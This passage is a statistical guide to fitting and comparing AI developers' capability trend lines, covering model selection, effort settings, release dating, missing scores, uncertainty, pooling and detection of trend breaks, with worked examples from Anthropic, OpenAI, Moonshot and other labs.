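Models that set a new record for their own developer are the most suitable for measuring how fast that company's best capability is rising. Anthropic uses this rule for its own trend line in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, ignoring models that do not advance the company's frontier. Epoch AI's rule for the overall frontier is stricter, because a model must also beat every other company's models. That rule is of little use for single developers because, since September 2024, it has admitted only two models from Google, one from Anthropic and none from Moonshot.

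Fitting only record-setters has two weaknesses. It favours lucky scores, because a model that scores too high by chance stays in the line and may keep out a successor that is slightly better but scores lower. It also hides stagnation. An analyst who fitted Google's record-setters at the end of July 2026 would have found a slope of 12.2, although Google's best score had not risen for five months. One remedy is to add the company's best score so far as an extra point at the date of the analysis, which lowers the slope to 8.4 in this case.

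### Effort settings

A model's score also depends on its effort setting. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort. Its low-effort score is one point below that of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis paid $0.98 per task to run Opus 5.5 at low effort and $10.04 at maximum effort.

A trend line that mixes effort settings can easily be misleading. Suppose a company's previous model scored 50 at maximum effort and came out six months before a model with Opus 5.5's scores. The company's line rises 16 points a year if the new model is also run at maximum effort, but falls 30 points a year if it is run at low effort.

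The usual convention is to use each model's best result, as Artificial Analysis does on its Progress Index charts. The comparison tables in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* likewise give results at each model's highest available effort unless otherwise noted. For its capability index, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark separately, across effort levels and the providers that host the model. For its own index, Anthropic treats every setting as a separate model, estimates a capability for each, and keeps the highest estimate.

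For example, suppose a model scores 60% on test A and 40% on test B at high effort, and 50% on A and 55% on B at medium effort. Epoch AI's rule would give it 60% on A and 55% on B, though no single setting produced both scores. Under either rule, a model also benefits from being tested at more settings, because each extra attempt can raise the maximum but never lower it.

A line fitted to maximum scores ignores cost. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort, for $1.27 per task. Anthropic leads it by 3 points at maximum effort, but OpenAI leads by 20 points at roughly a dollar per task. An analyst interested in what users can afford could fit a line at a fixed cost per task, which would probably rank the developers differently.

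### Internal use, announcement, access and weights

A model can have up to four dates, and they are sometimes months apart.

| Model | Internal use | Announcement | Public access | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | not known | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (early version) | 7 April 2026 | none (selected partners only) | none |
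| Kimi K3 | not known | 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | not known | October 2026 | same day | 4 November 2026 |

For Mythos Preview, scaling01 chose 7 April because it was unclear whether the model that Anthropic's staff had used since 24 February was the one in the system card, and nobody outside the companies knew when other models had become available internally. The system card supports this caution, since it describes the February model as the "first early version" and most of its evaluations used the final snapshot. Dating the final model's score to 24 February would credit Anthropic with a capability that the early version may not have had. Counting only publicly available models would exclude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's first model of that class for general use was Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff got the early Mythos.

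Epoch AI's data on open and closed models similarly contain two dates for o3, 117 days apart. If an analyst used the December date, o3 would follow its predecessor o1 by three days, and OpenAI would seem to have gained more than four ECI points in that time. The same data give a March 2025 version of GPT-4o the original model's publication date, May 2024, so an analyst who used the publication dates would place the update ten months too early.

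Dating every model of a company six weeks earlier moves the whole line six weeks to the left without changing its slope. Moving only one model does change the slope. In the example of five releases in one year, with scores from 140 to 153, dating only the last model six weeks earlier raises the slope from 12 to 13.2 points per year. For the slope, using the same kind of date for every model therefore matters more than which kind the analyst picks. The lag between two companies also depends on using the same kind of date for both, even if the dates within each company are consistent.

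Dating closed models by public access and open ones by the release of their weights makes an open model's lag longer if people could use it through a hosted service first. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro was available through the company's own services on the day of the announcement, with the weights to follow by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the release of the weights and puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score. Artificial Analysis had published results for K3.1 Pro by 27 October, so counting from the first hosted access would cut the lag to 56 days or less. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3 is 95 days. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) records the release of its weights on 27 July, but UK AISI and CAISI give 16 July as the release date, which would make the lag 84 days.

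Raschka's convention suits questions about what anyone can download and modify. For measuring a developer's pace, the first day outsiders could use the version that testers scored is usually the best date to use.

### When a score is missing

When Kimi K3 came out, it had an Intelligence Index score of 57 but no ECI score. scaling01 estimated its ECI score in two ways.

The first route converts one index into the other. It starts from the models that have scores on both and fits a curve through them. A straight line fitted badly because only the Intelligence Index is bounded. Applying the logit transform to that index first reduced scaling01's average error by 37%. The conversion then has the form

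ECI = a + b × logit(Intelligence Index / 100),

where the fit supplies a and b. For K3 the logit is ln(0.57/0.43), or 0.28, and the formula gives an ECI of 158.3. The 80% interval runs from 154.5 to 162.0. It comes from a bootstrap, a method in which the analyst draws many random samples from the data, with repeats, refits the curve to each and records how much the answer varies.

The second route uses K3's own results on ECI benchmarks. If a benchmark's difficulty D and discrimination α are already known, the ECI formula can be solved for the model's capability:

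C = D + logit(p) / α,

where p is the model's score. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, with discriminations of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that scored 70% on WeirdML and 90% on ARC-AGI would get a capability of about 156 from either test. Real results disagree more than this, and the fit looks for the capability that predicts all of them best. scaling01 had preliminary results from Epoch AI and Moonshot on about eight benchmarks, including FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond and a set of chess puzzles. They gave 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

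The conversion's interval has a lower confidence level than the direct estimate's, which makes the conversion look more precise than it is. If the errors are normally distributed, its 90% interval would be nearly 10 points wide, compared with a little over 4 for the direct estimate. scaling01 expected the direct estimate to be more accurate and used it for the rest of the analysis.

Epoch AI's later score for K3 was 157.3, inside both intervals and closer to the converted estimate. One case does not show that conversion is the better method. The direct estimate was probably too low because the first results included a poor FrontierMath score and few other tests to offset it. By contrast, 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight was on agentic tasks and short coding problems, by scaling01's count, and K3 was strong at coding.

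Moonshot's slope depends on which score is used for K3. A line through Moonshot's six models in Epoch AI's data rises by 12.7 points per year with K3 at 155.5, 13.7 with the later score, and 14.3 with the converted score. Each extra point for K3 adds almost 0.6 points per year to the slope, because K3 is at the end of the line.

Mythos Preview can be added to Anthropic's line only by converting its score, because Anthropic published that score only on an in-house version of the ECI that includes private benchmarks. Anthropic warns that these scores are not directly comparable to public ones, because few benchmarks and models link the two sets of results. scaling01 nevertheless converted the score to a public ECI of 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Charts should mark such converted points as estimates.

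A conversion formula also stops being valid when either index changes, so the formula from July does not work for scores from version 5 of the Intelligence Index.

Leaving out models without scores can also distort a developer's line. Epoch AI's data on open and closed models list Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max without an ECI score, but the September data give it a score of 153.6, four points above any earlier Alibaba model. An analyst who fitted the line before that score was available would have missed Alibaba's largest recent gain.

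### Models the public never sees

Developers usually have a model for some time before they release it, and they never release some models. A line through public releases treats each release date as the date the developer reached that capability. How much this distorts the line depends on whether the delay changes.

A company can seem to speed up or slow down only because it has changed the delay before it releases its models. Suppose its best internal model improves by 12 points a year. If the company always waits three months before releasing, its public line also rises by 12 points a year but stays 3 points below the internal one. If the delay instead grows from one month to four over the year, the first model comes out in month 1 and the last, 12 points better, in month 16. The public line then rises 12 points in 15 months, or 9.6 a year. If the delay shrinks from four months to one,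 the public line rises 12 points in nine months, or 16 a year.

Anthropic's releases in spring 2026 show how large the error in level can be. Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and scored 155.9, about 5 points below scaling01's estimate for Mythos. The public line then rose almost 5 points in 12 days, from Opus 4.8 on 28 May to Fable 5 on 9 June, although Anthropic already had a model close to Fable 5's level at least two months earlier.

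Comparisons between companies are misleading when some wait longer than others to release finished models. A company that releases each model as soon as it is ready will look closer to a more cautious rival than it is. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that this was happening, with OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their strongest models while Moonshot released K3. According to scaling01, Fable 5.1 had already finished training. If so, it waited at least 47 days, since Raschka's figures put its release on 1 September.

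Statisticians would call these models "missing not at random" because whether a model is missing depends on how capable it is. More public releases do not solve the problem. Adding the withheld models that outsiders know about can make comparisons worse, because it helps only the companies that disclose them. Anthropic, for example, published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, while other companies may have had unreleased models unknown to outsiders. A fairer approach is to compare only public releases, then repeat the comparison with a range of assumed delays for each company. If a one-month difference in delay reverses the result, public data are not enough to determine which company was ahead.

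## Fitting one developer's line and stating its uncertainty

Most developers have only five to ten models that belong on their line, so the fitted slope is a rough estimate. With t for a release date in years, y for a score and a bar for an average, the least-squares slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

For the hypothetical company with five releases in a year, this was 7.5 / 0.625, or 12 points per year. The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between the fitted slope and the true one when models scatter at random around a straight line:

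SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)², where s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of models, and s is roughly the size of a typical residual. The divisor is n − 2 because a line can fit any two points exactly, so only the other n − 2 carry information about the scatter.

Suppose the five releases come at even intervals over one year and s is 2 points. The standard error is 2 / √0.625, or about 2.5 points per year. For a 95% interval, the analyst multiplies the standard error by a factor from Student's t distribution. This factor is larger for small samples because s is uncertain. With five models the factor is 3.18 and the margin is about ±8 points per year, so a fitted slope of 12 is compatible with a true slope from 4 to 20.

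Moonshot's line is only slightly more certain. Its six models in Epoch AI's September data give a slope of 13.7, with a standard error of 2.4 and a 95% interval from 7.2 to 20.2. The typical residual is 2.0. In July, scaling01 put Z.ai's slope at 16.2, OpenAI's at 14.3 and Moonshot's at 13.8. These differences are much smaller than the margin of error on Moonshot's slope alone.

More data help, but a longer period helps more than extra models. With s still at 2 points and even spacing:

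| Releases | Period | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 2.5 | ±8.0 |
| 10 | 1 year | 2.0 | ±4.6 |
| 5 | 2 years | 1.3 | ±4.0 |
| 9 | 2 years | 1.0 | ±2.4 |

The drawback of a long period is that the company's pace may have changed along the way.

### Errors in the scores

The formula has no separate term for errors in the scores. Random errors make the residuals larger, so s partly reflects them, but with few models the residuals can be small by luck. In the hypothetical company's case, s was only 1.2, about the same as the average error in a single Moonshot score. If the residuals are smaller than the errors in the scores, the scores lie closer to the line than expected, and the line's standard error is too small.

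The published intervals around scores can also be too narrow, as with METR's time horizons. METR runs each model several times on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. They found that 83% of the sets of runs had only successes or only failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Repeated runs therefore add less information than their number suggests. For example, if the correlation between runs were 0.5, six runs would provide less information than two independent ones.

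METR's method also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human working time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. By their estimate, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their two methods predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Some of their horizons, for models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, which covered random variation around the assumed line but not the chance that the line was the wrong shape.

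Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so a developer's slope over the past year should barely change. A line for OpenAI that starts with GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, is more likely to change. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's series is therefore more reliable as a measure of relative ability than of the exact number of human minutes.

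### Errors that one company's models share

A company's successive models often share a base model. Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, is Kimi K2 with additional training. If an index overrates K2, it will probably overrate K2 Thinking too, so the two errors are not independent.

Suppose the correlation between the errors of neighbouring releases is 0.5 and halves with each further step. In the example of five evenly spaced releases, the true standard error is then about 1.5 times what the formula gives, mainly because errors that carry over from one model to the next can look like part of the trend and leave the residuals deceptively small.

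An error that is the same for all of a company's models moves the line up or down without changing its slope. If the error grows steadily over time, for example because each year's new benchmarks favour the company's speciality a little more, it changes the slope without showing up in the residuals, and only refitting the index with different benchmarks can reveal it.

### The weight of the first and last models

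Models near the ends of a line affect its slope most. Raising one model's score by a point changes the slope by (t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the model's release date in years and t̄ is the mean release date. For five releases evenly spaced over a year, the changes are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points per year. If the last score is 3 points too high, the slope rises by 2.4 points per year, but the same error in the middle model doesn't change the slope.

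For Anthropic's line, scaling01 obtained a slope of 25 ECI points per year with Mythos Preview and 18.1 without it. That model, whose score is a converted estimate, accounted for more than a quarter of the slope. Anthropic's line was the steepest of those compared in either case, but by a smaller margin without Mythos Preview.

The first model in a trend line can affect the slope as much as the newest one, but analysts discuss it less. In Epoch AI's September data, which do not include Mythos Preview, nine Anthropic models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) each set a new record for the company. A line through them rises by 15.5 points per year, with a 95% margin of ±3.5. Leaving out Fable 5 lowers the slope to 14.0. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts the line three months later and raises the slope to 17.3, which is a larger change.

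### Weighting by score error

Weighted least squares gives precise scores more influence than imprecise ones. For Moonshot the steps are:

1. Turn each 90% interval into a standard error, e, by dividing its width by 3.29. This gives 1.5 points for Kimi K3 and 0.8 for K2.5.
2. Estimate how much the models scatter around the line for reasons other than score error. The residual variance, s², is 4.1 and the average of e² is 1.4, which leaves v² = 2.7.
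3. Give each model the weight 1 / (e² + v²).
4. Recompute the slope, using weighted averages for t̄ and ȳ and multiplying every term in the two sums by the model's weight.

The slope falls from 13.7 to 13.2 points per year because K3, which raises the end of the line, has one of the widest intervals.

Leaving out v² is a common mistake. The weights then depend only on score error, so K2.5 counts three and a half times as much as K3 and the slope drops to 12.1. That gives K2.5 too much influence, because a model with a precise score can still be unusually strong or weak for its developer.

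### The bootstrap

The bootstrap can also give an interval for a slope. For Moonshot, the analyst draws six models at random from the company's six, with repeats allowed, and fits a line to them. One possible draw contains K2 and K3 twice each and K2.5 and K2.6 once each, which gives a slope of 16.1. Another contains K2.7 Code twice and no K3, and its slope is 10.5. After a few thousand draws, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes form a 90% interval.

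This interval is unreliable with so few models, because about a third of the draws leave out K3 and no draw can include a model that Moonshot might have released but did not. The method works better for long series.

An analyst can also resample the evidence behind the scores. Epoch AI calculates 90% intervals for its frontier slopes by refitting the trend in 500 bootstrap samples of the ECI. Anthropic gets the error bars for its models by refitting its index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These intervals reflect how precisely the tests measure existing models, but not the luck involved in any one release, so on their own they make a developer's short trend line look too certain.

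Epoch AI's forecast band combines both sources of uncertainty. Each of the 500 samples gives a line and a typical residual, from which Epoch AI calculates a distribution of likely scores for the next record-setting model. It then averages the 500 distributions and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles. The band is 8 points wide at the last record in the data, in June 2026, and 10 points wide by January 2027.

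### Leaving out one model at a time

A simpler check is to refit the line once without each model. For Moonshot this gives:

| Model left out | Slope from the other five |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 13.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (June 2026) | 15.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 11.2 |

The slope depends mostly on the last two of the six models, which were released five weeks apart. One raises the slope and the other lowers it, while the first four have little effect. K2.7 Code is the only one of the six that did not set a record for Moonshot, so fitting only record-setting models excludes it and gives a slope of 15.5.

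The same refit can show whether K3 broke with Moonshot's past. The line through the five earlier models reaches 152.9 on the day of K3's release, and K3 scored 157.3. To judge whether a surprise of 4.4 points is large, the analyst needs the standard error of a prediction for a single new model,

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²),

where s, n and the sums come from the five earlier models and t is the new release date. This gives 1.6 points and a 95% interval from 147.8 to 158.0. K3 is near the top of the interval but inside it. It was well above Moonshot's earlier line, but five models are too few to rule out that it was an unusually good release at an unchanged pace.

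### Partial pooling

When several developers each have a short series, their slopes can inform one another. If most companies improve by about 14 points per year, a slope of 25 from a handful of models is probably too high. Partial pooling therefore draws each developer's slope towards the group mean:

pooled slope = m + B × (b − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here m is the group's mean slope, b the developer's own slope, SE its standard error, and τ the standard deviation of the true slopes across developers. Suppose m is 14 and τ is 3. A developer with a slope of 25 and a standard error of 4 has B = 9/25 = 0.36 and a pooled slope of 18. Another developer, with a slope of 16 and a standard error of 1.5, has B = 0.8 and a pooled slope of 15.6, close to its own slope.

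τ isn't known in advance, and the simplest estimate of τ² is the variance of the fitted slopes minus their average squared standard error, or zero if the difference is negative. Applying this formula to the four slopes from scaling01 shows how fragile pooling is with few developers. This example assumes a standard error of 2.5 for each slope, about the same as Moonshot's.

| | With Mythos Preview | Without Mythos Preview |
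|---|---|---|
| Slopes (Anthropic, Z.ai, OpenAI, Moonshot) | 25, 16.2, 14.3, 13.8 | 18.1, 16.2, 14.3, 13.8 |
| Variance of the slopes | 27.2 | 3.8 |
| Estimate of τ² | 21 | 0 |
| Anthropic after pooling | 23.2 | 15.6 |
| Moonshot after pooling | 14.6 | 15.6 |

The method preserves most of the differences between the four companies' slopes when the data include Mythos Preview's disputed score. If that one score is removed, the slopes vary less than random error alone would make them vary, so the method gives all four companies the same slope.

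Pooling hides a true outlier when the developer's series is short and the rest of the group is tightly clustered. In the example above, a developer that really improved by 25 points per year would appear to improve by 18, and would look ordinary until more releases reduced its standard error. Pooling is also inappropriate when analysts already have a reason to expect a developer to differ from the others, such as far more computing power. Analysts can reduce the problem by using a distribution for the true slopes that allows for occasional extremes, and by publishing the unpooled slopes next to the pooled ones.

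A related result in Nguyen and Fithian's study favours pooling. METR's original method estimates separately for each model how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A version with one steepness for all models did better on 11 of the 12 measures. This steepness is unrelated to release dates, but the reason for pooling is the same: many noisy separate estimates can predict worse than a shared one.

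### Breaks in trend

A straight line is the wrong summary if the pace itself has changed. The simplest alternative is a line with one bend,

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − k),

which has slope b before date k and slope b + c after it. Epoch AI fitted this to the frontier, the 17 models that set a record among 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for k and kept the one with the smallest squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

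A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise each extra parameter. Both favoured the bent line, AIC by a ratio of 13.5 to 1. That ratio is probably too high for only 17 points, and a standard small-sample correction to AIC lowers it to 4 to 1 or less. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

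The size and date of the change are less certain than its existence. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points per year for the earlier slope, 13 to 18 for the later one, and 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, could still be the cause, even though OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, just after the interval ends. The two parts of a bent line have to meet. If capability jumped that month and then rose faster, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump, because the line would need time to climb to the new level.

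Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, allowed for such a jump and judged each curve by how well it predicted models it had not been fitted to. The report compared eight candidates:

| Curve | Form |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one break | BIC decides whether to include the break |
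| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fits every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and records the prediction errors for later models. It then adds the next model and repeats. Before seeing the results, it chose errors over the following six months as the main measure. It also tested whether dropping any one observation would change which curve ranked first.

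Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On these, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so it is clear that progress sped up, but not whether it is still speeding up. A single line was best on the fourth measure, the coding test WeirdML, but Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Epoch AI also cautioned that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers can therefore train models most effectively.

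In Epoch AI's September update, the frontier rises by 14 points per year for reasoning models and by 6 for earlier models. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points above the older line. If a developer's history includes this change, fitting one slope to the whole period combines two different rates and a jump into a single number.

### How many releases it takes to detect a break

Epoch AI needed four years of record-setting models from every company to find a rise of about 7 points per year. A single developer has far fewer models, and a change in slope is harder to measure than a slope. If the break falls in the middle of a long, evenly spaced series, the standard error of the change in slope is about four times that of a single slope fitted to the same data.

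The table below assumes quarterly releases, a typical residual of 2 points and a break at the middle release. The last column gives the smallest change in slope that a test at the 95% level would detect four times out of five.

| Releases | Period | Standard error of the change | Detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 year | 9.6 | over 50 |
| 9 | 2 years | 4.1 | 14 |
| 13 | 3 years | 2.4 | 7 |
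| 17 | 4 years | 1.6 | 5 |

A developer would therefore need about 13 releases over three years before an analyst could reliably detect a change as large as the one in the frontier. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the analyst knows the date of the break beforehand. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the best one is more likely to get a false alarm, and so needs stronger evidence.

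Recent breaks attract the most interest but are the hardest to confirm. If a company has nine releases and only two came after the break, the slope has to change by about 19 points per year for the break to be detectable, assuming residuals of 2 points. With residuals of 1 point, the required change halves. Claims that a company has just sped up therefore depend heavily on how closely its earlier models followed a line.

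### Anthropic's fit to its own models

Anthropic began testing its own trend line for breaks in April 2026. It watches for them because its safety policy has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that the line has few points, but argued that the past trend was steady enough for a meaningful departure to show.

The scores come from Anthropic's in-house ECI, which it estimated from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic fitted one line to its record-setting models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

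*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives the slopes behind the lowest ratio, which are 15.5 points per year before a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it. The ratio rises when the break comes later, because the second slope then depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. This can be checked with a passage from the Opus 4.7 system card, quoted in a comment on the analysis. A line through eight Anthropic models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points per year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it. If Opus 4.6 was on the line in February, reaching Mythos Preview's score two months later required a pace of about 48 points per year, or 3.6 times the old one. The same 5.8 points spread over a longer period would give a much smaller ratio. The high ratios therefore reflect one surprising score and a short interval, and give little information about a lasting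 pace.

Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. It was least sure about the choice of benchmarks, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and a different selection could raise or lower the model's score. It accepted that the trajectory had bent upwards, but attributed the gains to human research and did not know whether the faster pace would last.

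A single model's score fits a one-off jump and a steeper trend line equally well, but the next model's score can distinguish them. Mythos 5 came out nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic put it at 161.3, compared with 158.9 for Mythos Preview on the same recalculated scale. The 2.4-point gain is close to the 2.3 points expected at the old pace of 13.6 points per year, and less than half the 5.0 expected at the steeper pace of 28.8. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued from a higher level, which is the more natural reading. However, the test is weak because the 95% interval for Mythos 5 extends about 4 points either way.

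Claude Opus 5 followed in July with an estimate of 162.1, about as far above the old trend as the Mythos models. Anthropic saw no further change in slope but called the evidence inconclusive. Although the estimate was the highest so far, its difference from Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error, so Anthropic treated Opus 5 as not having advanced the frontier and left it out of the slope calculation. A rule that counted every new record would have included it and made the later slope flatter, because Opus 5 gained less than a point in six weeks.

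## Comparing slopes between developers and with the leading group

In a July 2026 study, scaling01, a pseudonymous analyst also known as Lisan al Gaib, compared developers on two capability scales. The study found that Chinese developers were catching up with the American leaders on the Intelligence Index but not on the ECI.

The study covered seven developers: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai from China. Because the Intelligence Index cannot exceed 100, scaling01 fitted it with a sigmoid (the logistic curve) instead of a straight line. In its simplest form the curve is

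score = 100 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the developer reaches a score of 50 and k is its pace in logits per year. OpenAI and Anthropic followed almost the same curve. Google was already behind the best Chinese models, and scaling01 thought its trend looked poor as well. Moonshot had the steepest curve of the four Chinese developers, steep enough to overtake Anthropic if both continued.

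The ECI has no ceiling, so straight lines suit it. For this scale scaling01 gave the slopes of four developers:

| Developer | ECI points per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25 |
| Z.ai | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 14.3 |
| Moonshot | 13.8 |

Moonshot, the fastest Chinese developer on the first scale, is the slowest of these four. Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly equal slopes on the Intelligence Index, but here their slopes differ by more than 10 points a year.

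### Why the two scales disagree

A score ceiling can make a follower seem to improve faster than it is. scaling01 at first suspected that this explained why Chinese developers' scores on the Intelligence Index had been rising faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025. But after a logit transform, Moonshot and Z.ai still reached higher peak rates.

The arithmetic of the sigmoid shows why the transform changed so little. At any moment the curve rises by

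k × score × (100 − score) / 100

points per year. This is largest at a score of 50 and hardly changes near it. Kimi K3 scored 57. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 in June, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page that tracks the lag of open models on the same index. With k = 1, a developer at 57 gains 24.5 points a year and one at 60 gains 24.0. The ceiling on the whole index therefore explains almost none of the recent difference. Single tests inside the index may be much closer to their own ceilings, and a transform of the average cannot correct for that.

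Very low scores cause more trouble. The index uses today's hard tests, so models from 2023 score very low, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy. A score of 5 that should have been 7 changes the logit by 0.36, while the same two-point error at a score of 50 changes it by 0.08. A developer whose early models scored very low can therefore have an unreliable slope even after the transform.

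The choice of tests probably matters most. In July, more than half of the Intelligence Index consisted of agentic tasks and short coding problems, which suited K3. The ECI also draws on tests such as FrontierMath, where K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. If followers improve faster at coding and agentic work than at mathematics, they will catch up on an index made up mostly of those tasks but stay behind on a broader one. scaling01 similarly concluded that the catching up was confined to specific domains and tasks. The gap between the leader and open-weight models was wider after the Intelligence Index's tests changed in October, which fits this explanation.

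Epoch AI also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Such tuning would distort the slopes only if it grew stronger over time, or if an index shifted its weight towards tests that developers have tuned for.

The two scales also covered different models. Mythos Preview has a large effect on Anthropic's ECI slope, but it was not among the top three models on the Intelligence Index. Those were Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and K3, in that order. So the difference between "the same trajectory" and "10.7 points a year faster" is not due only to the scales.

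### Testing a difference between two slopes

To test whether two developers really differ in pace, an analyst can fit both lines in one regression:

score = a + b × t + c × D + d × (D × t)

D is 0 for models from the first developer and 1 for models from the second. The last two terms are zero for the first developer, so its line has slope b. The second developer's line has slope b + d. The coefficient c is the difference in level on day zero, and d, the coefficient on the developer-by-time term, is the difference in slope. The test is whether d is further from zero than chance would explain.

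If the errors of the two developers are independent, the standard error of d is

SE(d) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the separate slopes. Five evenly spaced releases over a year, with a typical residual of 2 points, gave a standard error of 2.5 points per year. For two such developers SE(d) is 3.6. The regression has ten models and four coefficients, which leaves six degrees of freedom and a factor of 2.45 from Student's t distribution. The 95% margin is therefore about 8.8 points per year.

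Applied to the ECI slopes in the July study, this margin gives:

| Pair | Difference in slope | Outside the margin of 8.8? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Moonshot | 11.2 | yes |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 10.7 | yes |
| Anthropic and Z.ai | 8.8 | borderline |
| Z.ai and Moonshot | 2.4 | no |
| Z.ai and OpenAI | 1.9 | no |
| OpenAI and Moonshot | 0.5 | no |

Only differences that involve Anthropic come close to statistical significance, and none do if Mythos Preview is excluded. The ranking of the other three developers could easily be due to noise, but their rates of improvement may still differ. The interval for Z.ai's slope minus Moonshot's runs from about −6 to +11 points per year, so either company could be improving much faster than the other.

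With so little data, the test also misses real differences. Two developers with five releases each would have to differ by about 12 points per year for the test to detect the difference four times out of five. A typical developer improves by only slightly more than that each year. With nine releases each over two years, the margin falls from 8.8 to about 3.

Some analysts instead check whether the two slopes' confidence intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. Each slope in the example has a margin of error of 8 points, so the intervals separate only when the slopes are 16 points apart, nearly twice the difference that the proper test requires.

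The formula for SE(d) also assumes that the two developers' errors are independent. If a refit of the index raises both developers' recent scores, much of that error cancels in the difference, and the formula overstates the uncertainty. If new benchmarks favour one developer's speciality, none of that error cancels, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

### The same period for every developer

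A fair comparison needs the same selection rule and, as far as possible, the same dates for each developer. The table below applies one rule to all seven developers in Epoch AI's September data, including only record-setting models released since February 2025.

| Developer | Models | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 5 | 16.4 | 2.0 |
| Moonshot | 5 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
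| OpenAI | 8 | 14.4 | 1.3 |
| Alibaba | 6 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Google | 5 | 9.7 | 1.4 |

The slopes for Z.ai and OpenAI almost match those in the July study. Anthropic's large lead is gone, partly because Mythos Preview is absent and partly because of the starting date. A line from Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) to Mythos Preview, using scaling01's converted score for Mythos Preview, rises by 24.4 points per year. A line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six months before Opus 4.1, to Fable 5 rises by only 17.7 points per year, even with Mythos Preview included.

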